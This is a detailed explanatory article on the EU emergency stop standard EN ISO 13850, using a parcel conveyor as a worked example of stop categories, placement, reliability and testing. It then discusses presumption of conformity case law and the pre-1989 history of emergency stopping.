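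A new standard, EN 50742, is meant to fill the gap on corruption. Its public enquiry ended in February 2026, and CEN and CENELEC aimed to publish it in October and have it cited before the regulation applies. The timing matters most to makers of certain higher-risk machines, who may assess their own products only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body. Manufacturers asked for more time, but in April the Commission did not expect any delay to the new rules.

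The 2025 request set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the most urgent standards, and CEN and CENELEC missed it for some of them. On 21 October 2026 IBF Solutions reported that the Commission was still preparing its first list under the regulation and expected to publish it before the end of the year. The list does not appear to have come out by early December.

EN ISO 13850 should be one of the easier standards to cite again, because the regulation's text on emergency stops is almost the same as the directive's. The most likely gap is the new requirement on testing safety functions. A manufacturer designing a lathe for sale in February 2027 cannot yet be sure of the presumption of conformity, even for the emergency stop.

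## Designing an emergency stop to ISO 13850

ISO 13850 has 11 pages and leaves most of the electrical detail to other standards. A conveyor is a better example than a lathe of how these standards fit together, because people work all along it and it usually runs with other machines. Suppose a manufacturer is designing a 30 m flat-belt conveyor that carries parcels at 2 m/s from a loading station to a sorting machine. A shorter conveyor feeds it. The calculations for this example are illustrative. The clause numbers come from the 2015 edition, which BSI sells as BS EN ISO 13850.

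In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Some familiar features of an emergency stop are only recommendations in ISO 13850.

### Whether the conveyor needs an emergency stop

Clause 1 excludes machines "where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk". This exclusion matches the directive's exemption, but the clause gives no test for applying it. *Not-Halt- und Not-Aus-Einrichtungen* (2024), from the German accident insurer BG RCI, provides one. It lists eight situations that call for an emergency stop and concludes that almost every machine meets the criteria. The conveyor meets several, because nobody can see all 30 m from one place, staff sometimes run the belt slowly with a guard open to clear a jam, and a passer-by might notice a trapped sleeve before the operator does.

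BG RCI makes exceptions for some machines in chemical plants. Stopping a cooling pump, for example, could let a reaction run out of control. Delaying parcels is not dangerous, so this reason for an exception does not apply to the conveyor.

Clause 4.1.1.3 calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure", so it does not replace guards. This matches the directive's rule that it must back up other safeguards. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019) describes how designers usually first remove what hazards they can, then add safeguards and complementary measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risk. The gaps where the belt runs onto its rollers therefore need guards, however many stop buttons the conveyor has.

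BG RCI also notes that workplaces still confuse an emergency stop with *emergency switching off*, which protects people from electric shock by cutting the supply at once. The conveyor's main hazard is movement, and a moving belt may need power to stop quickly.

### How the belt should stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, a support page from a maker of electrical equipment, gives the definitions, which work out as follows on a conveyor:

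| Stop category | Power to the motor | Effect on the belt | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Coasts to rest, unless a mechanical brake stops it | Yes |
| 1 | Stays on until the belt is still, then goes off | Slows under control | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on throughout | Slows under control, with the motor still powered | No |

Clause 4.1.3 of ISO 13850 permits only stop categories 0 and 1 and leaves the choice to the risk assessment. IEC 60204-1 has the same rule, which the motor maker JVL quotes in a manual. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, explicitly rules out category 2 for stopping when there is danger, probably because it leaves the motor powered and a powered motor can start again if its controls fail. Category 2 is closer to the directive's operational stop, which lets an operator pause the machine and resume quickly.

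Many conveyors have an electronic drive that controls the motor's speed. *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, by the safety controls maker Pilz, matches category 0 to a drive function called "safe torque off", which prevents the drive from turning the motor. It matches category 1 to "safe stop 1", in which the drive slows the motor before switching off the torque.

Clause 4.1.3 makes the directive's phrase "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks" more concrete. The designer still has to work out how quickly that is, because ISO 13850 sets no stopping time and its scope excludes the details of braking.

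Suppose a worker takes 1 second to react and press the stop. The belt, running at 2 m/s, travels 2 m in that time. If it then coasts evenly to rest in 4 seconds, it travels another 4 m at an average of 1 m/s, for a total of 6 m. A drive that slows the belt evenly to rest in 1 second cuts the distance after the press to 1 m and the total to 3 m.

Stopping the belt in a quarter of a second instead of one second would save only another 0.75 m, but it would raise the deceleration from about a fifth of gravity to about four-fifths, enough to make many parcels slide or topple. A note to clause 4.1.1.5 lists "an optimal deceleration rate" as one way to stop a machine in an appropriate manner. One second seems a reasonable compromise for parcels, though a belt carrying glass bottles might need longer.

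A category 1 stop also has a weakness, since it depends on the drive to slow the belt. If the drive fails to do so and a timer cuts the power after 1 second, the belt travels 2 m during the worker's reaction, 2 m before the timer acts and 4 m while coasting. The total of 8 m is worse than cutting the power immediately. The designer therefore adds a spring-applied brake that engages whenever the power goes off. If the brake stops the belt in 1 second, the total falls to 5 m. The brake also works in a power cut, when the drive might not.

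Removing power does not always bring a machine to a *safe state*, in which the halted system creates no unacceptable risk. Werner and colleagues warn that their example circuits assume the machine is safe without power. A flat belt is safe without power once it has stopped, but the load on a steep belt could drag it backwards unless a brake held it.

### Which machines stop together

ISO 13850 uses the term *span of control* for the section of machinery that an emergency stop device stops. Under clause 4.1.2, each span normally covers the whole machine. A designer may divide a line into several spans if, for example, stopping everything could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Designers can use spans of control to apply the directive's rule on stopping "all related equipment" where its continued operation would be dangerous.

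The clause requires the designer to consider, among other things, how much of the machine people can see from the device and whether they could recognise a danger there by sight, sound or smell. On this line, the feeding conveyor has to stop with the main belt, because if it kept delivering a parcel every 2 seconds, 30 parcels would pile up within a minute and some would fall on people.

The sorting machine also takes parcels from other conveyors, so it can keep running when the trouble is at the loading station. But it has to stop if somebody's arm is caught between the belt and the sorting machine, so the emergency stop device at that end has to stop both machines. The two spans of control overlap, which clause 4.1.2 permits.

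Under clause 4.1.2.1, pressing one device in such a division must not increase the risk in any span or prevent another device from stopping its own span. People must also be able to tell, from where they stand, what a device stops. Under the standard, a pictogram or an obvious location is preferable to text, since nobody should have to read instructions in an emergency.

### The devices and where they go

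Clause 4.3 turns the directive's phrase "clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible" into rules about colour, shape and position. The part that a person presses or pulls must be red, and any background behind it must be yellow as far as practicable.

IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a maker of stop buttons, quotes clause 4.3.7, which recommends against text or symbols on the button or its background. The recommendation covers even the words "emergency stop". IDEC argues that people react faster to the colours than to words, especially words in a language they do not know. This is plausible, but IDEC gives no measurements. BG RCI is slightly more permissive and accepts pictograms.

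Under clause 4.3.2, every operator control station needs an emergency stop device unless the risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary. The risk assessment also determines whether other locations need one, such as the entrances, exits and loading areas mentioned in the clause. Hand-operated devices should be between 0.6 m and 1.7 m above the floor or platform where people stand. The word "should" makes this a recommendation, so a device at 1.8 m does not automatically breach the standard, although its designer ought to have a reason for placing it there.

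The conveyor gets three buttons: one at the loading station, one at the transfer to the sorter, and one beside the drive, where maintenance staff work. These are not enough by themselves, because a worker who had to run 10 m to a button at 2.5 m/s would need 4 seconds to reach it. The belt would travel 8 m in that time, which is more than the 3 m that controlled braking saved.

BG RCI recommends pull cords for long distances. A red cord along each side of the belt, with a switch at one end, puts a stop within reach almost everywhere and brings the number of devices to five. Safety specialists from the sensor maker SICK say in Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024) that the switch must also detect a slack or broken cord. Otherwise, a worker might pull a cord that was no longer attached to anything. They draw on North American standards, but clause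 4.4 of ISO 13850 also sets rules for cords.

IEC 60947-5-5 covers the inside of an electrical stop device. It requires a mechanical latch and contacts with *direct opening action*. An ordinary switch may rely on a spring to separate its contacts, and the spring may be too weak if a surge of current has welded them together. In a direct-opening switch, a rigid link carries the force of the hand to the contacts and pulls them apart.

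DGUV Test's *Zusatzanforderungen für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung von elektrischen Not-Halt-Geräten mit mechanischer Verrastfunktion* (2019), the rules of a German certification body, allow no springs or other elastic parts in the link between the actuator and the contacts. The contacts must open and stay open even if a spring breaks or the bridge between them comes loose, and examiners may simulate such faults. Examiners also heat the device to at least 40 °C for eight hours, load its contacts with their highest rated current for ten minutes and then operate it ten times. They run a second round without current at −5 °C or colder.

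These rules exclude an emergency stop on a touchscreen, because pressing glass cannot force a contact open. A touchscreen may also lose power, or a programmer may change what it displays. A specialist from IDEC told Control Design that a remote control could still trigger the stop if it supplements the required device.

The conveyor's main power switch is a poor choice for the emergency stop, although it could in principle serve as one and might save the cost of a button. In the paper that rejected the flap stop, the European Commission's Machinery Working Group accepted this as an exception but preferred a normal stop device wherever possible. A main switch can perform only a category 0 stop, and BG RCI says it is slower to operate than a mushroom-shaped button, particularly in gloves.

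Passing trolleys could also hit the button at the loading station. Under clause 4.5, the designer should prevent accidental operation through the button's location as far as practicable, and avoid a protective collar unless other measures are impracticable. Moving the button to the side of the station away from the aisle is probably enough. If the designer does use a collar, BG RCI says people must still be able to press the button with their fingers, the palm, the heel or edge of the hand, or a fist.

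A technician might also plug in a portable control panel while setting up the belt. Its stop button looks the same when the panel is unplugged but does nothing. Under clause 4.3.8, the conveyor must have at least one emergency stop device that is always available, and the designer must help people recognise inactive devices. The designer could use a button that lights up only when active, or provide a proper storage place for the unplugged panel.

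### How reliable the stop must be

The directive requires that control system faults not lead to hazardous situations, but it does not set an acceptable failure rate. Clause 4.1.5.1 of ISO 13850, as quoted by IDEC, requires at least performance level c under ISO 13849-1 or safety integrity level 1 under IEC 62061, another standard for safety-related controls. Performance levels run from a, the weakest, to e. Each corresponds to a range of *dangerous failures* per hour. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is a fault that prevents it from working when someone uses it.

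The upper limit for level c is 3 dangerous failures per million hours. If the conveyor runs for 4,000 hours a year, the expected rate at that limit is:

3 ÷ 1,000,000 × 4,000 = 0.012 dangerous failures a year

That is about one failure every 83 years for each conveyor, so a manufacturer with 1,000 of them in service could expect about 12 failed stops a year. Most would injure nobody, because a failed stop does harm only if an emergency occurs before somebody finds the fault.

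A designer who wants the stricter of the two permitted minimums should use the performance level. Safety integrity level 1 is less strict, allowing up to 10 dangerous failures per million hours, or one every 25 years on this conveyor.

The limit applies to the combined failure rate of the whole chain. ISO's text divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements, which here are the button or cord switch, the safety controller, and the drive with its brake. If each element had 1.2 dangerous failures per million hours, each would qualify for level c on its own, but the total of 3.6 would be too high.

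The button is rarely the part that operates most often. Its manufacturer states a *B10D value*, the number of operations by which a tenth of such devices will have failed dangerously. ISO 13849-1 estimates the mean time to a dangerous failure by dividing this value by a tenth of the yearly operations. For a button with a B10D value of 100,000 that people press 50 times a year, the estimate is 20,000 years. A contactor, the heavy relay that switches power to a motor, might have a B10D value of 1,000,000 but operate 40,000 times a year in normal use, so its estimate is only 250 years. A better button would therefore do little to make this design more reliable.

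According to BG RCI, a single channel of well-tried components can reach level c. In the simplest circuit, current flows through the closed button to a contactor, and pressing the button interrupts the current. A broken wire does the same, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the emergency stop. Engineers call this single-channel structure "Category 1", which is unrelated to stop category 1.

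Level c is a minimum. For machines whose type-C standard sets no level, BG RCI recommends level d when full guarding is not feasible, people often work near the danger and an injury could be irreversible. Its example is a pull cord on a machine that cuts profiles. The conveyor's guards cover its dangerous gaps, so level c should be enough. If workers had to load parcels by hand beside an open roller, they would rely on the cord for much of the protection a guard normally provides. The cord would then need level d, with a structure in which no single fault disables the stop.

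Designers often connect several stop devices in series, so that any of them breaks the same circuit. This wiring is cheap, but it can undermine performance level d because the controller detects fewer faults, and DGUV Test requires button manufacturers to warn about this. For example, if each device has two contacts on separate channels and one contact in the loading-station button has failed, pressing that button opens only one channel, and the controller may report a fault. But if somebody then presses and resets a working device on the same circuit, both channels open and close normally, and some controllers clear the fault. The loading-station button then has only one working contact, and the controller no longer shows a fault.

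### Resetting the stop

Clause 4.1.1.2 follows the directive's rules on latching and restarting, and states explicitly that no start command may work until somebody releases the device. On the conveyor, after somebody twists the button out or resets the cord switch, the belt stays still until an operator gives a new start command.

Clause 4.1.4 requires that users be instructed to inspect the machine for the reason for the stop before they release the emergency stop device. This inspection matters most with a pull cord, because the person resetting the switch may be 30 m from the person who pulled the cord. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 allowed a reset only at the place where the stop began.

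The 2015 edition advises against buttons that need a key for release. The key seems useful for controlling the reset, but somebody could hit one left in the button and injure a hand. IDEC, which sells padlockable buttons, suggests padlocks instead, so that each maintenance worker can lock the pressed button and keep the key. Padlocks may prevent a careless reset, but under a note to clause 4.1.1.2, an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. Anyone reaching into the rollers should therefore first isolate the conveyor from its power supply and lock the isolating switch.

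### Pressing without thinking about the effects

Clause 4.1.1.6 requires a design in which the decision to use the emergency stop "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The 2006 edition applied this only to "the machine operator". The current wording has no such limit, so it also covers a visitor or cleaner who happens to be nearest.

The designer has to think through the effects of an emergency stop in advance, for every device and every situation in which somebody might use it. With five devices, three operating modes and a belt that may be empty or full, the conveyor already has 30 cases. In each, the designer asks whether stopping could drop a load, trap someone or disable something that people need. Clause 4.1.1.2 gives releasing trapped people and suppressing fire as examples of functions that must still work after the stop.

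If one of the cases is dangerous, the designer has to change the machine rather than put a warning sign beside the button, because people should not have to think before they press it. For example, if the belt carried hot goods out of an oven, stopping it could leave some of them inside to catch fire. The emergency stop might then also have to shut off the heat, or a separate mechanism might have to clear the oven.

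The rule also limits how finely a designer can divide the line. If two identical buttons were side by side, one to stop the belt and one to stop the sorter, a worker would have to choose between them, so the device at the transfer stops both the belt and the sorter.

The disruption caused by a stop also matters, though the clause does not mention it. If every stop spoiled an hour's production, workers would learn to hesitate before pressing the button. Orderly braking that leaves the parcels in place limits the disruption when someone presses it by mistake, which probably helps safety as much as it helps the warehouse.

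This is harder to check than a colour or a failure rate, because even if a tester tries all 30 cases, the designer may have overlooked another.

### Testing and documenting the design

The designer starts with a written specification of the emergency stop: what triggers it, which parts stop and how quickly, how reliable it must be, and how people reset it. ISO 13849-1 requires such a specification for every safety function. The annex to the Slovak edition, *STN EN ISO 13849-1* (Úrad pre normalizáciu, metrológiu a skúšobníctvo Slovenskej republiky, 2023), links only this part of the standard to the directive's section on emergency stops.

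Validation then compares the finished control system with the specification. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) divides the work into a plan, lists of possible faults, analysis, tests and a record of the results. The analysis matters because no practical test on one conveyor could confirm a rate of 3 failures per million hours. Tests are better at finding mistakes in how the system behaves.

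Suppose the designer had chosen a category 0 stop and left out the brake. The motor would go quiet as soon as somebody pressed the button, so a hurried tester might approve the design. A checklist based on clause 4.1.3 would also miss the error, because category 0 is permitted. The tester could find it by running the fully loaded belt at 2 m/s, pressing the button and measuring how far a chalk mark travels. The mark would move 4 m instead of 1 m. Since a brake could safely have stopped the belt sooner, the design would fail the "as quickly as possible" test. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from the company's product documentation, warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts, but a person already caught in the belt can't follow that advice.

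Another mistake is a start control that lets the machine restart as soon as the emergency stop is reset. Suppose a conveyor has a switch with "run" and "off" positions, and the drive runs whenever the switch is on "run" and the emergency stop circuit is closed. Pressing the emergency stop button stops the belt, but releasing it closes the circuit and restarts the belt at once, perhaps while a colleague is still freeing a sleeve. A tester who turns the switch to "off" before the reset will miss this fault. To detect it, the tester has to leave the switch on "run", press the button, release it and watch the belt. The manufacturer can correct the design by making the controller require a new start command after every reset.

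Other tests are just as simple:

| Test | Correct result | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the start button down while pressing the emergency stop | The belt stops and stays still | 4.1.1.2 |
| Use every device in each operating mode | Everything in its span stops, and nothing falls | 4.1.1.5 and 4.1.2 |
| Stop the belt, then use the device at the transfer | The sorter stops too | 4.1.2.1 |
| Detach the far end of a pull cord | The belt stops | 4.4 |
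| Disconnect a wire in the stop circuit | The belt stops | 4.1.5 |

The manufacturer records the results. The instructions for users must explain the span of control of each emergency stop device, the inspection before a reset and, if the conveyor has a portable panel, how to recognise an inactive stop button.

Testing continues after the machine is sold. For workplaces, BG RCI calls for a competent person to inspect and operate each emergency stop at least once a year, and more often where conditions require it. Staff should look for obvious defects before each use but need not press the button if that would interrupt work. At the limit for level c, with a yearly test that finds every fault, a failed stop would go unnoticed for six months on average, and about one emergency press in 170 would do nothing. Monthly tests would reduce this to about one in 2,000.

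## Claiming the presumption, and judging a design that departs from the standard

Once an emergency stop has passed its tests, the manufacturer can declare that the machine conforms to the law and start selling it. Two presumptions may then help. First, national authorities must regard a machine with a CE marking and a declaration of conformity as lawful, whether or not its manufacturer used a standard, although they must still carry out checks on the market. Second, a manufacturer that applies a cited harmonised standard gains the presumption of conformity.

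If an inspector doubts that an emergency stop meets the law, a manufacturer with only the first presumption must be able to prove that it does. A manufacturer that followed EN ISO 13850 does not have to provide further proof on the requirements the standard covers, so the inspector has to show that something is wrong.

### What the presumption covers

For EN ISO 13850, the presumption covers only the directive's section on emergency stops, and only if this kind of stop suits the machine. A standard can also incorporate clauses of another standard by referring to them. For example, if a type-C standard for lathes requires a stop built to the 2015 edition of EN ISO 13850, the clauses it refers to count as part of the lathe standard. They normally keep their effect even after CEN replaces the 2015 edition.

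A manufacturer gains the presumption by building the machine to the standard and needs nobody's approval to do so. A laboratory's certificate cannot create the presumption.

A machine that is presumed to conform may still be unsafe. The committee that wrote the standard may have overlooked a hazard, or the machine may have one that the standard does not address. A manufacturer must therefore assess its machine's risks even if it applies standards throughout.

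### Whom it binds

*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2016, began with a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction laid the centre's floors on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier under Irish sales law.

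An Irish court found that the rock did not meet the national version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard for construction materials, particularly in its sulphur content. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether judges had to presume that rock produced under the standard was fit for purpose. It also asked whether only the tests named in the standard, carried out when the rock was supplied, could show otherwise.

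The Court answered no to both questions. The presumption exists only to let products circulate freely in the EU, so it binds the authorities that control access to the market. It does not determine whether a seller has kept a contract. By the same reasoning, a factory that sues over a faulty emergency stop could win even if the stop met EN ISO 13850. The judgment did not deal with claims by injured workers, which follow other rules, but it gives manufacturers little reason to expect the presumption to protect them against such claims.

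The Court also held that a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". A private body writes it, and manufacturers may prove compliance in other ways, but the standard determines whether a product gains the presumption, and the Commission initiates, manages and monitors its drafting. The Court can therefore interpret the standard for all member states. A government may not impose extra requirements for market access on a product that meets the standard.

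This gives the standard legal consequences for anyone who chooses to use it, though it remains voluntary. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, argues that the judgment prepares the way for judges to become more involved in technical standardisation. The case concerned construction products, but three months later the EU's General Court relied on the judgment in a dispute about a lawnmower.

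### When it ends, and who has to prove what

*GGP Italy v Commission* (General Court, 2017) concerned an electric lawnmower made by Global Garden Products. Latvian officials obtained several in April 2013 and had one tested. Its blade came within 87 mm of the rear wall of the housing. The 2010 edition of the relevant standard required at least 120 mm, but the 2006 edition, which the manufacturer had applied, gave no figure. The law required only that guards be "an adequate distance from the danger zone".

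Latvia objected to the mower even though it had a CE marking and the notified body TÜV Rheinland had examined it. The distributor withdrew the mower, and in 2015 the Commission found Latvia's action justified.

The dispute was about when the 2006 edition had stopped giving a presumption. The Official Journal normally gives an end date for a replaced edition, but here the Commission had left it blank, with a note that the end date was generally the date the standards body withdrew the old edition. CENELEC had set the withdrawal date at 1 September 2013, and the manufacturer said it had stopped making the mower by then.

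The Commission argued that the 2006 edition had never given a presumption of conformity under the current directive, because it had been cited under the previous one. The General Court disagreed. It held that citation is a legal act, so it lasts until the Commission clearly ends it, and that manufacturers must be able to foresee when that will happen. On the Commission's reading, manufacturers would have lost the use of about 200 standards when the directive changed in December 2009.

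A mower with an 87 mm gap therefore had the presumption if it reached the market on 31 August 2013, but an identical one that reached it the next day did not. The later mower could still be legal, but its manufacturer would have needed other evidence that the gap was adequate.

Latvia could have rebutted the presumption. The General Court said that authorities may act against a machine that follows a cited standard only if they prove that it breaches an essential requirement. Officials might have shown, for example, that a user's foot could reach the blade. Instead, they relied entirely on the newer standard, and the Court annulled the Commission's decision. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* (2018) declared the Latvian measure unjustified five years after Latvia had taken it.

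The ruling will probably be less useful to manufacturers in January 2027. The old citations survived the 2009 change of law because nobody had repealed them, but this time the Commission has expressly repealed the whole list.

The burden of proof is different for a manufacturer that names a standard but does not follow it. *Brunswick Bowling Products v Commission* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned machines that reset bowling pins. Brunswick had declared that the machines met a standard requiring walkways 500 mm wide, but the machines' walkways were 190 mm wide. Sweden banned further sales. Brunswick replied that authorities in Denmark, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom had found the machines compliant.

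The Court held that those findings did not bind Sweden. Because Brunswick had chosen the standard, it had to apply it correctly and in full or show that another solution was just as safe, and it had done neither. Brunswick also complained that the Commission had never asked for its technical file, the set of documents that shows how a machine meets the law. The Court replied that this did not shift the burden of proof to the Commission.

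An authority with doubts about a machine normally first asks the manufacturer to correct or withdraw it by a deadline. If the manufacturer does not comply and the machine could endanger people, the authority must restrict or ban it and notify the Commission. The Commission hears both sides, may order tests and decides whether the measure is justified. If it is, the other member states must act as well. If the fault lies in the standard, the case also leads to a formal objection.

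### The paperwork with and without the standard

Suppose two manufacturers sell similar lathes. One applies EN ISO 13850 in full, while the other uses its own emergency stop design. Both need a technical file and a declaration of conformity, but the documents differ:

| Document | Manufacturer applying the standard | Manufacturer using its own design |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Shows that a stop of this kind suits the lathe | Also justifies the alternative measures |
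| List of specifications | Names EN ISO 13850 and the requirement it covers | Names the other specifications used, and any clauses of the standard that still apply |
| Evidence | Results of the checks in the standard | Evidence that the design meets the law and is at least as safe as the standard |
| Declaration of conformity | May name the standard | May name individual clauses, but not the standard as a whole |

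Both manufacturers must keep the file available for at least ten years after making the last lathe of that type. National authorities can ask for the relevant parts, but customers have no right to see them. If a manufacturer fails to produce the file, officials may treat that as grounds to doubt that the machine is lawful, but it does not prove that it is unlawful.

The second manufacturer has more to do mainly because it must provide its own evidence. According to the Commission, a cited standard indicates the *state of the art*, meaning the most effective technical solutions generally available at a cost that is reasonable given the harm they prevent. An alternative must be at least as safe, so the manufacturer can't save money by settling for less safety, and it still has to study the standard to know how safe its own design must be.

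How hard a departure from the standard is to defend depends on what the manufacturer changes. Suppose it uses two magnetic sensors that check each other instead of contacts that the user's hand forces open. It can calculate the failure rate, simulate faults and compare the results with those for an ordinary button. A blue button would be much harder to defend. People recognise a red one partly because almost every emergency stop is red, so tests would probably show that they take longer to find a blue one. Better engineering inside the button would not help. The law allows both departures, but the manufacturer could realistically defend only the sensors.

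The cost per machine also depends on how many machines the manufacturer sells. If, hypothetically, the sensors saved €4 per lathe and the extra evidence cost €20,000, the manufacturer would have to sell 5,000 lathes to break even. A small manufacturer is therefore likely to buy a standard button. Component makers have already designed and tested such buttons, and can spread the cost over all their customers.

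The General Court recognised this difference in the lawnmower case, calling the other ways of showing compliance "more onerous", but it gave no figures. Departing from the standard can still be worthwhile if the standard would rule out a better product. The Commission says that standards are voluntary so that they do not keep innovative machines off the market.

### When a standard avoids a notified body

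An ordinary lathe does not need a notified body, even if its emergency stop departs from EN ISO 13850. Standards matter more for the 23 categories of higher-risk machinery in Annex IV of the 2006 directive, which include certain devices for lifting people. The manufacturer of such a device can assess it without a notified body only under three conditions:

- One or more cited type-C standards apply to the machine.
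- Those standards cover every essential requirement that applies to it.
- The manufacturer follows them in full.

If any of these conditions is not met, the manufacturer has two options. In an *EC type-examination*, a notified body studies the technical file and inspects and tests a sample machine. Under *full quality assurance*, the notified body instead audits the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its machines, and fully reassesses it every three years. The second option suits a company that often launches new models, because it does not have to submit each one for examination.

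A small departure can therefore have a large effect. If a manufacturer of lifting platforms follows its type-C standard in everything except the emergency stop and chooses a type-examination, the notified body examines the whole platform, not just the stop. A lathe manufacturer that made the same change would only have to add evidence about the stop to its own file.

A manufacturer of Annex IV machinery can also lose the right to assess its own machine if the Commission restricts the citation of a standard the manufacturer relies on. The manufacturer then needs a notified body. The 2023 regulation keeps the link between standards and self-assessment for many higher-risk machines, so the restrictions the Commission is considering for 2027 could mean that more manufacturers need notified bodies.

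### Four devices and what decided their status

The Machinery Working Group's 2014 paper on emergency stop devices shows how officials judge unusual designs. The group's opinions do not bind a court, but manufacturers can learn from them what inspectors are likely to accept. The group ruled out the flap stop and classified light curtains and mats using only the wording of the law. It relied on a standard to accept the main power switch, and on both the law and a standard to judge protective collars.

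The directive's rule on availability was enough to exclude the flap stop, even though its colours matched EN ISO 13850. A manufacturer might solve the problem with a flap that always springs shut, but would have to show that the flap could not jam or stay open.

The group took its picture of the flap stop from a Danish document numbered 2005-19, which suggests that officials had been discussing the device for about nine years. The law may have caused part of the delay, because the express rule on availability did not apply until the end of 2009.

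The law also decided the case of light curtains and mats, because the directive has separate requirements for protective devices. Someone who sees a colleague caught in a lathe needs a control to press, and should not have to walk into a light beam to stop the machine. A standard cannot override the directive, so it could not remove the requirement for an emergency stop by calling a light curtain one.

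For the main power switch, the group relied on EN 60204-1, the European version of the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The directive's emergency stop section does not mention power switches, but the standard allows one to serve as an emergency stop if the operator can reach it easily, it is red, and any background immediately around it is yellow.

The switch must also be able to interrupt the current of a running motor safely. Some switches can do this themselves, but those designed mainly to isolate equipment need an extra contact that makes another device cut the current before the main contacts open. Otherwise, an electric arc could damage the switch. The group's preference for an ordinary emergency stop device does not appear in the clause it quoted, so a manufacturer that meets the clause has a good argument for its design even if an inspector prefers a button.

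The group objected to full protective collars because the directive requires quick access. The standards had no test for collars in 2014, so the group left manufacturers to prove that a particular collar was suitable.

A manufacturer that wanted a full collar therefore had to design both the collar and a convincing test. It might have asked people to hit the button quickly with a palm, a fist and a gloved hand, then compared the results with an uncovered button's. Another manufacturer could have chosen an easier test, and two inspectors could have disagreed about the same collar. The 2015 edition of EN ISO 13850 reduced this uncertainty by adding rules on collars.

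## Judging whether this mechanism made emergency stops universal

Emergency stops are the norm on European factory machines, but they are not universal. Machinery law contains exemptions and exclusions, and BG RCI also accepts that pumps, compressors, powered valves and stirrer motors in chemical plants may go without one.

Older machines are another gap. BG RCI reports that some used machines still have no emergency stop, but gives no number. VBG, another German accident insurer, accepts this in *Anforderungen an die Sicherheitstechnik* (2015) for very large lathes and for machines that coast too long after the power goes off. VBG's advice is more lenient than the test for a new machine, whose manufacturer has to ask whether a better brake would make an emergency stop worthwhile.

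No published survey seems to show what share of machines in use have an emergency stop, and official complaints are a poor substitute. According to Certifico's *7° Rapporto sorveglianza Direttiva macchine* (2013), the Italian ministry responsible had received 3,023 reports of suspected non-compliant machines by June 2013, about 98% of them from public bodies. These reports could concern any legal requirement, from guards to instructions, and inspectors report machines they suspect rather than a random sample.

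The belief that nearly all machines have emergency stops is therefore based mainly on the breadth of the legal duty and on what specialists say about it. In 1998 a German insurers' institute wrote in BIA-Info's *Not-Aus-Einrichtungen an Maschinen und Anlagen* that machines must "as a rule" have one. This describes what the rules require, and nobody appears to have counted how many machines actually have one.

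### Four steps from the law to the button

The case for crediting the EU mechanism is a chain of four steps, and each has a rival explanation:

| Step | The EU mechanism's part | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A stop becomes the default | Machinery law requires one unless an exemption applies | National rules and employers' duties were already pushing the same way |
| Stops share one design | EN 418, and later EN ISO 13850, describe it | Manufacturers were already using the design |
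| That design is the cheapest to defend | The presumption of conformity spares the manufacturer further proof | Any well-known standard gives much of the same advantage |
| Buying a stop is easier than inventing one | Component makers sell stops built to the standard | Component makers would have sold them anyway, to customers worldwide |

The causal chain is plausible as a whole, but rival explanations are strong enough that counting red stop buttons would not confirm it. The history before 1989 is the best test of the chain's first two steps.

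### Emergency stopping before 1989

Governments were regulating emergency stopping long before the New Approach. The British *Factories Act 1937* required every workroom to have a device that could promptly cut the power to its transmission machinery, the shafts and belts that drove the machines. Someone caught in a belt might have depended on a colleague to cut the power, which would stop every machine on the same shaft.

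The 1937 Act also contained parts of a more modern rule. It let a minister order factories to fit a particular class of machine with a device that "stops a machine forthwith in case of danger". A factory that used a different device had a defence if that device was at least as effective, much as a manufacturer today may depart from EN ISO 13850. The Act also made it an offence, punishable by a fine of up to £100, to sell a new power-driven machine with certain exposed bolts or gears. But it did not require sellers to supply an emergency stop. Unless a minister had made regulations for that kind of machine, its maker and buyer could decide whether to have one.

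The workroom rule lasted for decades and spread to other countries. Parliament repeated it in the *Factories Act 1961*, and it was still in force in 1991. Ireland's 1955 Act, in the Irish Statute Book, has the same wording. India's Factories Act of 1948, reproduced on the legal website Tilak Marg, requires devices in every workroom for cutting off power "in emergencies". None of these provisions describes a button or specifies what happens when somebody releases it.

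German practice was much closer to today's. VBG dates the present form of the emergency switch to 1974, 15 years before the first machinery directive and 18 years before EN 418. It is a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow base that locks when pressed. The design may come from VDE 0113, a German standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The catalogue entry for DIN's *Specifications for the electrical equipment of manufacturing and processing machines* dates the standard to December 1973. VBG does not name the design's origin, so the link is only a reasonable guess based on the dates.

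Europe also had a common electrical standard for machines before it had a machinery law. The IEC published the second edition of IEC 204-1 in 1981. A modified version became the European standard EN 60204-1 in 1985, and DIN's *Electrical equipment of industrial machines* (1986) added it to the German standards. It was a predecessor of the standard that now defines the stop categories. Engineers in several countries were therefore already working from one document, although no EU machinery law yet gave it a presumption of conformity.

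Germany also had a binding rule, VBG 5, which its accident insurers issued and which took effect on 1 April 1986. It required an emergency switch if the operator could not safely reach the main switch or the on switch from the workstation. The emergency switch had to stop the dangerous movement as fast as possible, and the operator could work it by hand, knee or foot. A small lathe with its main switch beside the operator therefore did not need an emergency switch.

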